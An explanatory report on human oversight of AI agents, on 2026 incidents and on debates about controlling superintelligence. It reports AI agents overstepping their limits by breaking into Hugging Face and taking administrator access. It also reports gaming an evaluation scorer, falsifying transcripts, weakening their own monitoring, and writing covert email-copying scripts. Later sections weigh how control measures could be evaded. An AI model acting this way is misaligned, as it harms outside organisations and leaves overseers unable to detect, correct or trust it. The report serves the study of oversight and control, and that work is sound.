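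The auditors could check a random sample of projects. If the responsible people fail to understand a quarter of the company's projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. No AI company has tried the method, and staff may learn to prepare for the questions. A team could also understand a design well enough to pass and still miss a hidden flaw in it. Still, the audits would show whether people understood the work they approved, which merge rates and review counts cannot do.

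### Why a high catch rate may not be enough

Even a careful reviewer is likely to miss at least one harmful action if there are enough of them. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions over some months, and a reviewer has the same chance of catching each one, regardless of whether she caught the others. If that chance is 99%, the probability that she catches all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it is 95%, the probability falls to about 0.6%. To have a 99% chance of catching them all, she would need a 99.99% chance of catching each one.

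A reviewer who stops 95 out of 100 small wrong payments is useful, because the company can refund the rest. But if a single action could leak every customer's data, the company should remove the agent's access to the data rather than rely on her.

A second reviewer helps a lot if the two make unrelated mistakes. Two such reviewers who each catch 95% of problems would together miss one in 400, and the chance of catching all of 100 problems would rise from 0.6% to 78%. The AI reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied may add much less, because they may share blind spots with the models that wrote the code.

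In practice, a reviewer's misses are unlikely to be independent. She may never miss a type of fault she knows well, but a trick she doesn't know will get past her every time. She could therefore have a perfect record for a long time, then miss fault after fault once the agent started using that trick.

How much people review can matter more than how well they review it. When people review 68% of changes, and harmful changes are no more likely than others to reach a person, the chance that people would review all of five harmful changes is about 15%. Better reviewers could not raise this figure, but the company could raise it by having people review more changes, or by identifying dangerous changes and sending those to people.

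### What the rules ask of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Once the Act's high-risk rules take effect, providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for signs that it is malfunctioning, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

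This is a sensible list of what an overseer needs, but it sets no standard for how well she has to do the job. A provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the overseer might still miss half of the system's errors. Knowing about the bias also does little to help someone who has twice as many cases as she can read. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how much the overseer has to understand. Manheim and Homewood object that it relies on oversight without evidence that it works, and leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight. The software company's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk under the Act.

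Manheim and Homewood argue that an overseer has to understand how a system's parts interact and how the system responds when conditions change, and that this often requires instruments. A driver, for example, judges speed much better with a speedometer. Overseers of AI agents have few instruments as simple or trustworthy as that.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in July 2026 that nobody has yet made oversight a measurable requirement that specifies when people should intervene, what they must be able to reverse and who is accountable. It considers this gap more pressing as agents begin to direct other agents. It also warns that adding a human reviewer, at the end of a process or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. The Panel would assign people to work that involves high uncertainty, that requires detailed knowledge of the context or ethical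 judgement, or that computers cannot yet check. In the software company, the engineer would leave routine edits to automatic tests and spend her two hours on the changes to the payment system.

A measurable requirement for the company might specify how quickly staff must be able to stop the agent, how far back they must be able to undo its edits, and what share of planted faults reviewers must catch. To show with 95% confidence that its reviewers catch at least 99% of such faults, the company would have to plant 299 of them, and the reviewers would have to find every one.

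## What did the incidents of 2026 show about detecting and stopping AI agents?

A company can set a time limit for its staff to stop an agent, but it finds out whether they can meet that limit only when something goes wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which noticed within three days of the first break-in. OpenAI took nine days to realise its own agents were responsible, although its monitors had raised alarms before the attack began.

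### The task and the attack

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires an agent to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Under the instructions, any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access, and let them fetch software from an internal store.

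Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had used the software store as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

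Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to controlling several groups of machines. The damage to customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which the agents reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests.

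### What the agents wanted

The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their transcripts for the intended method. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent could have earned full marks just by submitting the flag.

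OpenAI instead describes the motive as a search for the solutions themselves. Fortune (2026) also reported that the agents were looking for answers, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues have better evidence on motive, because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. But they had only six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. They warn that the model made errors and may have given too charitable a picture of the agents.

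Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group. This contradicts Fortune's article, published a month before the investigation, which said that the AI didn't know it was hacking.

Being part of the group made agents much more likely to attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few per cent of them attacked. But 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of those joined in. A test of agents working alone could have made the model look much safer than it was.

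### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face found the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. It had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

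Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in the company's research systems. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its models were probably responsible, and announced this on 21 July.

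OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the software store offline, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

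Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym 23 days after the June alert. A more sensitive alarm would not have shortened this delay, because the alarm had gone off and staff had found the right cause. OpenAI lacked a rule requiring staff to stop the test after such a finding until somebody understood it.

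This account of the warnings comes mostly from OpenAI itself. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues excluded the company's safeguards and its response.

### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The runs cannot have been ended to stop the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about it. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

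Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it blocked ExploitGym and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything running on that family of models, but on 29 July they found another copy still in use. OpenAI does not suggest that this copy had been hiding. A company running many versions of a model in many experiments can lose track of some copies and so fail to shut them down.

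Stopping the agents also did not undo what they had done. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind. They used the keys to regain administrator control of the software store, then took control of a group of machines in OpenAI's cloud.

The agents had also damaged some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsified what a command appeared to do or return. These cases were small experiments in which the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but human investigators rely on the same transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with those 96 cases.

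### The other incidents

Anthropic also found that its models had attacked real organisations. Hindustan Times describes four incidents in which evaluators had connected models to the internet by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real business for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed, and an internal model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the earliest of these three incidents dated from April. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read someone's personal information after its attempts to abort the task had failed. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* adds that Meta reported a similar case in early August, in which a model bypassed another company's security.

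In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*) and updated its framework for reporting them (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*). Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent got past an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped the run. The company announced a wider pause five days later. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

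*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the October cases involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes agents that weakened internal safety monitoring while working on tasks, including one that later denied it.

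On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI thinks, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers hide in material an agent reads.

A dash in the table means that these accounts give no date.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Event to disclosure |
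|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI 19 July | 20 July | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July | 5 days; 10 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Claude Opus 4.6 reads personal data | – | – | – | September | – |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | – | – | By 25 September | – |
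| OpenAI agent escapes during training | 20 September | – | – | By 25 September | 5 days at most |
| Two "critical" OpenAI incidents | – | Months after the event | – | By 16 October | Months |
| OpenAI agents weaken monitoring | – | – | – | By 21 October | – |
| OpenAI agent writes email-copying scripts | Some weeks earlier | – | – | 18 November | A few weeks |

In the Hugging Face case, the attack spread from one machine to several groups of machines in 13 hours. OpenAI took about 15 times as long to detect suspicious activity after the break-in began. OpenAI's ten days in this case were still short compared with the months that some other incidents took to become public.

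### Capability, containment or monitoring

These failures need different remedies. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had underestimated what its agents could do, as the events of early July show. It closed the flaws it knew about, but the agents found another within about a day of restarting. Fixing flaws one at a time is a poor defence against agents that find new ones this quickly. A second barrier that doesn't depend on the first would help more, and OpenAI says it is now building several independent layers of defence.

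Anthropic's incidents were mainly set-up errors. Even a perfectly designed sandbox cannot contain an agent if somebody leaves it connected to the internet. A simple program can catch this error by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each test and cancelling the run if it succeeds. Better knowledge of the models' abilities might have made staff more careful, but it would not have revealed the open connection.

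The two critical cases in October are the clearest failures of monitoring, because OpenAI did not discover them for months. The obvious remedy is more monitoring, and agents must also be unable to interfere with it, since some agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring. For example, the agent at the software company from earlier sections should not have permission to edit the program that monitors it.

In the September escape, the monitoring seems to have worked better than the barrier, because OpenAI stopped the run. The email scripts are evidence about what an agent is inclined to do. If OpenAI's suspicion is right, training meant to reduce one danger created another, and a stronger sandbox would have limited the harm without removing its cause.

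Monitoring can also work well when people act on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after staff saw it take unwanted actions. OpenAI restored limited access only after adding monitoring that follows a whole run instead of judging each action alone. It published the paper on 20 July, the day it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face breach.

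### Tests on the live internet

AISI's tests with live internet access are among the few cases where the number of runs is known. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity runs (8.2%). With so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, at about 4.5% to 14%. Hindustan Times reports that the actions included attempts to manipulate people, and that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These counts are a weak basis for comparing the models because a single run can contain several actions.

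AISI measured the 8.2% with safeguards off, on tasks that ask for attacks, so it should not be applied to ordinary use. Most users never set such a task, and the released products have filters, instructions and monitors that these runs lacked. After the July breach, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked systems outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and harness from its coding product could cut that rate by more than 99%. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs it checked. OpenAI produced these results itself, after it knew what to look for.

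Even if the 8.2% rate fell a hundredfold, a company with 10,000 equally demanding runs a day would have unsanctioned actions in about eight of them.

The higher rate is also still relevant to developers' own tests. To find out what a model can do, developers remove the safeguards that are in place for users, often before they know how capable the model is. The July breach and Anthropic's four incidents all happened during evaluations.

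### Were these losses of control?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls such events "significant loss of control". Hindustan Times quotes him as saying in November that the agents escaped, broke into Hugging Face, then came back and took over a large part of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's report confirms that agents gained administrator control of machines in its research environment and its cloud, but it attributes the cloud takeover to a different model and says that customer data and products were unaffected.

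Others find the incidents less alarming. The Korea Times notes that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The agents were also pursuing tasks people had given them, and nobody has reported that they fought to stay running. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents wrote that they would wait for access to return. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

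The set-up errors strongly support this reading, especially in Anthropic's cases. If a model attacks a real company because its instructions describe a fictional one, people have pointed it at the wrong target. The argument from assigned tasks is weaker, because OpenAI had told its agents to use one specified flaw, and they knew that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". An agent can do great harm pursuing a score without wanting power or survival for its own sake.

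People regained control, but partly by luck. Most of the coordinating agents stopped for reasons nobody has explained, and the victim, Hugging Face, happened to have good detection. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, the first known opportunity to connect the agents to the attack would have been OpenAI's alert six days later.

The July breach probably was a loss of control under the UN Panel's definition for at least nine days, because OpenAI could not reliably constrain or stop agents whose attack it did not know about. It falls outside the strict definition that Bengio and colleagues use. The Korea Times article also cites their judgement, made before July, that current systems lack the capabilities to bring about a loss of control. The breach is a reason to give that judgement less weight now, though it doesn't refute it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the incident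 "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

### The incidents nobody counts

An incident becomes public only if it is detected and disclosed. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the state alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and disclosed only 27 of these cases. Inc. Russia reports a further allegation that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about intrusions, most of which had never become public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the suit singles it out for a problem that all large developers share.

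If the state's figures are right, OpenAI disclosed about a third of the cases it knew about. If it had noticed only half of all cases, the public would have heard of about one in six. Nobody knows what share of cases companies notice, so nobody can calculate the total from the published incidents.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. That is about 340 a month, so the centre must be using a much broader definition than Bengio and colleagues. The increase could mean that agents misbehaved more often, or that more people looked for misbehaviour after the Hugging Face disclosure. After July, OpenAI searched millions of past runs with improved methods, which could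 add to its count even if its agents had become safer.

The kinds of cases that were published may also be unrepresentative. The agents in July were easy to notice because they crashed a service on 4 July and took thousands of actions inside Hugging Face the following week. An agent that read one file with a stolen password and then stopped would have been much less likely to set off an alarm.

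## Could people control systems more capable than themselves?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were skilled at hacking, but people could still work out what the agents had done and shut them down. Some researchers think this would be impossible with a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best people in practically every field. Others think people could control very capable systems with much the same methods they use for other dangerous technology. No superintelligence exists, so both sides have to argue from theory, analogy and the behaviour of weaker systems.

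### Control as a contest

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that people could not control systems more capable than themselves. He defines meaningful human control by five properties. People must be able to understand the system (comprehensibility), change its goals (goal modification), set limits on what it does (behavioural boundaries), overrule it (decision override) and turn it off (emergency shutdown).

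One of his arguments runs roughly as follows:

1. Controlling a superintelligence would be a contest, because limits and corrections would get in the way of its goals.
2. The superintelligence would be faster, more strategic and more capable than the people trying to control it.
3. The more capable side wins such a contest, whatever limits it starts with.
4. People would therefore lose control.

The third step is the most doubtful. A club player can beat a chess grandmaster who starts without most of her pieces, and people can similarly handicap an AI system by limiting what it starts with, including its hardware and permissions. But the handicap lasts only if the system cannot acquire what it was denied, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents took administrator access that nobody had given them. The handicap needed to offset a given capability gap has to be found by experiment, and in Engels and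 colleagues' oversight games it varied greatly with the task.

People may also get only one attempt. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that if people activate a superintelligence before anyone has worked out how to give it the right goals, they could never regain control or change those goals. If that is right, people could not learn from their first defeat the way OpenAI could in July.

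Aguirre also argues that control would fail even if the system had perfect motives. He compares the people overseeing it to a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of her company's speed. Her 40-hour week would last 2,000 hours for the company, or about a working year. In his newsletter *Import AI 435*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) finds the analogy persuasive. He describes well-meaning staff who gradually find ways around the chief executive because they cannot keep waiting for her.

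The chief executive could insist that the company wait for her before it does anything irreversible, such as selling a factory. If she thought for an hour, the sale would be delayed by 50 company hours, but she would still control it. If the company ran at only twice her speed, the delay would be two company hours. So the analogy only works if waiting would hurt the company too much, and Aguirre argues that it would because of competition and the economic pressure to delegate. There is some evidence for this in the company that He and colleagues studied, where people reviewed a shrinking share of changes as output doubled.

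Some of the five properties can also hold without the others. Developers cannot fully explain why current models behave as they do, but they can switch them off. If people could not understand a superintelligence, they would lack meaningful control by Aguirre's definition, but they might still be able to stop it. Conversely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it.

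Despite his argument about contests, Aguirre accepts that developers might in theory build a controllable superintelligence from formally verified systems, whose designs they can prove correct, by expanding capability gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI cannot be "fully controlled". Even if he is right, people might still keep a good deal of partial control.

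### A proof about all programs

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that containment is impossible in principle. The argument starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it would harm people. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program eventually stops, which is known to be unsolvable. For any program T, one could write a new program that runs T in isolation and does something harmful once T has stopped. The new program would harm people exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops.

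To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume it could run any program a computer can run and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no control strategy could always both block it when it would do harm and let it act otherwise.

The proof covers all programs at once, however, and engineers need a guarantee only for the one they are building. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop, but anyone can see that a program that only counts to ten will. Engineers can also choose a design that makes the proof easier. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification provides such guarantees for applications such as train scheduling. They object that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted.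 They may well be right, but that is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Their standard for containment is also strict, because it requires allowing every harmless action. The theorem does not rule out a cautious gatekeeper that runs only the programs it can prove safe, though this gatekeeper would reject many harmless ones. A gatekeeper could also prove a narrower property than harmlessness. For example, the software company might prove that its agent cannot write to the payment folder, even though it cannot prove that the agent will do no harm. This would still leave the loophole through files outside the folder.

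The proof does not depend on the size of the capability gap and applies equally to phone apps, so the theorem does not show how capable a system has to be before control becomes difficult. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

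### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Some people argue that a weaker overseer cannot control a stronger system, citing a law that the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. *Ashby Ch 11*, an online rewrite of his chapter, introduces the law with a game played on a table of letters. One player, the source of disturbances, chooses a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and chooses a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

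| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator can always get "a" by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. Without column γ, she cannot get "a" when her opponent chooses row 3. With only two responses to her opponent's three choices, she cannot guarantee the same outcome every time.

Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states the general rule as an inequality:

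V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) is the variety left in the outcomes. K is the variety that passive buffering removes, as when a thick wall reduces the temperature swings a heating system must correct. If variety is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, three disturbances, two responses and no buffering leave at least 3/2 outcomes, which rounds up to two.

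Applied to AI, the argument is that a more capable system can do more things than its overseers have responses for, so some of its actions will get past them. But a more intelligent system does not necessarily have more variety in its actions. If an agent can send only three commands, its overseers have to deal with only those three, even if it considers a million plans. One response can also cover many disturbances. In Ashby's table, no column repeats an outcome, but a working off switch is like a column with "a" in every row.

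The law is more worrying if the agent can change the table. An agent that finds a new software flaw adds a row, as OpenAI's agents did in July. An agent that disables the off switch removes the regulator's best column, and one that hides its actions stops her from seeing which row it has chosen. So whether a more capable agent defeats the regulator depends on whether its advantage lies in skills like these. Having enough responses is also only a minimum requirement, since the regulator can still choose the wrong one.

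### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that people can control systems more capable than themselves. They separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that capability may keep rising indefinitely, but they think people would lose control only if capable systems also gained power, and that people can prevent this. For example, a hospital's AI system could be better than any doctor at diagnosis and still be unable to order a drug.

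Most of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor prefer are familiar from engineering and security. People give a system only the access its task requires, audit it before and during use, and make its actions reversible where possible. Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that having a person approve every action would work, because that person would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less safe competitor.

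They also argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and expect it to have no great advantage over such people in most real work. In nuclear reactors, for instance, narrow automatic tools do the parts that need superhuman speed while people control the reactor as a whole. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of older systems, however, found that adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI alone was better than the person alone.

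The July breach counts against another of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises. They think risk arises mainly when people deploy AI, and they expect a system to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with more. The agents in July attacked during an evaluation, before anyone had tried them in such work, and took access that nobody had granted. Passing a test is also weak evidence that a model can be trusted if the model recognises that it is being tested.

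Other parts of the episode support Narayanan and Kapoor. Hugging Face used AI tools to find the intrusion and stopped the remaining agents by revoking their access, an ordinary security measure. Safeguards on commercial models hindered its investigation. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that making models useless for security work would deprive defenders of tools while determined attackers trained their own models.

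Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do much to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise had a worse safety record and lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that market forces failed to prevent harm from social media, where it is much harder to trace a harm to a product. A hidden fault that an AI agent leaves in a company's software may be closer to the social media case than to a car crash. Their analysis also excludes military AI, where the pressure to loosen control could be especially strong.

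### States and corporations

People already partly govern organisations that are more capable than any individual. No employee of an aircraft manufacturer could design an airliner alone, and no citizen understands everything a government does. Laws, courts, elections and strikes still constrain these organisations. This suggests that people can limit and correct something without fully understanding it.

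Aguirre draws the opposite lesson from corporations. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he notes that companies pursuing profit acquire political influence, become secretive and undermine science that shows their products do harm. He expects capable AI systems to do the same, faster and more effectively, so corporations are at best evidence that people could partly control such systems.

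Even that evidence applies poorly to AI, because organisations are made up of people, who work at human speed, can go to prison and sometimes refuse orders or talk to journalists. A group of AI agents may have no such dissenters. Most of the agents in the July attack were copies of a single model, and they took part even though they recognised that the attack was unethical.

Governments can also hire lawyers, economists and engineers as able as those in the companies they regulate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit for the idea that people need cognitive abilities similar to those of whoever holds power in order to contest it, because they have to recognise when the power holder is interfering with them arbitrarily. A regulator could not hire people who match a superintelligence, so it would have to rely on other AI systems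 and decide whether to trust them.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from history that a stronger party usually remakes its surroundings to suit itself, and that the weaker party loses nearly all influence. But in a typical conquest, the weaker side did not design the stronger one or own the equipment it depended on. The analogy with corporations is most useful for AI systems that are about as fast and capable as a large company and still need people to run them, and it becomes less useful as systems surpass that level.

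### Do well-motivated systems need less control?

A system whose goals match people's has no reason to use its abilities against them, so better motives could make up for weaker control. Suppose a company is 95% sure that its agent has good motives, and the limits it places on the agent would stop a badly motivated one 90% of the time. The chance that the agent has bad motives and gets past the limits is 0.5%. If a more capable agent could get past the same limits 50% of the time, the company would have to be 99% sure of its motives to keep the risk at 0.5%.

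Reaching 99% confidence is hard because a model's propensities are difficult to test, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. The company would therefore need its best evidence about the model's motives when its limits on the model are weakest.

An AI with good motives won't always leave people in charge, either. Aguirre gives the example of a chatbot that disobeys its user by refusing to help with a poison, though the refusal may be good. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare would have an incentive to weaken human authority. Suppose people mistakenly block one in twenty of its good plans. The agent could do more good, by its own measure, if people came to rely on it and stopped objecting.

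An agent that treated each objection as evidence that its plan was bad would have less reason to do this. But the more capable the agent was than its overseers, the weaker that evidence would be. Researchers therefore also study corrigibility, which *Cognitive Comparability* describes as an agent's cooperation with correction and shutdown despite incentives to resist. They don't yet know whether developers can make a system corrigible when it is capable of resisting.

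### Which advantages matter most

Nearly all these arguments depend on what the system is better at. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. Even among narrower abilities, some affect control much more directly than others.

| Advantage in | Controls it weakens most | Controls more likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Few, unless a discovery breaks encryption | Permission limits, computer-checked proofs |
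| Cyber operations | Permission limits, sandboxes, monitoring software | Physical disconnection |
| Persuasion | Human approval, decisions to shut down | Limits that no single person can lift |
| Strategy | Rules written for known dangers, one-off tests | Narrow permissions, reversible actions |

A superhuman mathematician that can only submit proofs for a computer to check would be far less dangerous than a moderately superhuman hacker with internet access. The hacker could attack the software that contains it, and a persuasive system could influence the people who decide whether to shut it down. Clark, in *Import AI 414*, describes an experiment in which language models, particularly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were better than people at leading others towards both correct and false answers. Superior strategic ability could make these other abilities more dangerous. For instance, an agent might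 behave well until the staff who relied on it had forgotten how to work without it.

These advantages also combine. Disconnecting a computer stops a hacker only if nobody can persuade an employee to reconnect it. A general measure of capability would hide which advantages a system has, so two systems with the same average score could pose very different problems for their overseers.

### What measurement could settle

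Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They say persuading someone to accept a small cost, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, is not a fair test, since people often donate willingly. The experiment Clark describes was about answers to questions, so it doesn't settle the matter.

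Researchers can also measure how often people with AI tools catch planted sabotage, and whether that rate falls as the hidden system improves. They can compare how fast agents find new software flaws with how fast defenders fix them. These results would show whether a given handicap still makes up for a given capability gap in a particular domain. If defenders kept up over several generations of models, Aguirre's claim that the more capable side always wins would look much weaker. If defenders fell steadily behind, the case for relying on ordinary security would weaken.

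Measurements on weaker systems leave more doubt about much stronger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk could be zero and research might establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until they measured its path more precisely. Astronomers could do this because the asteroid already existed, but nobody can take measurements of a superintelligence before someone builds it. If losing control of one would be irreversible, the observation that settled the question would come too late for people to act on it.

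Measurement cannot settle what should count as control. People who could stop a system but not understand it would lack meaningful control by Aguirre's definition, though some might consider a reliable off switch enough. Experiments also cannot determine how much authority people should give up to a system that looks after them well. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even well-aligned superintelligent agents would probably be a kind of existential catastrophe, a conclusion that depends on the high value its writer places on human autonomy. Someone who cares mainly about health and prosperity could accept every factual claim in the post and still welcome those agents.

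## What do developers do when they cannot tell whether a danger level is reached?

Most leading developers follow written safety policies that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. A capability threshold is the level at which a model needs stronger safeguards. These policies are easy to apply when tests clearly show whether a model has reached a threshold. For some of the most capable models of 2025 and 2026, the tests were inconclusive, so companies had to choose safeguards without knowing whether the models needed them.

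### How policies tie thresholds to safeguards

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it. The July breach of Hugging Face shows why safeguards matter during development. The agents attacked during a test, and most were copies of a model OpenAI had never released.

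Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), when a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds", company bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient.

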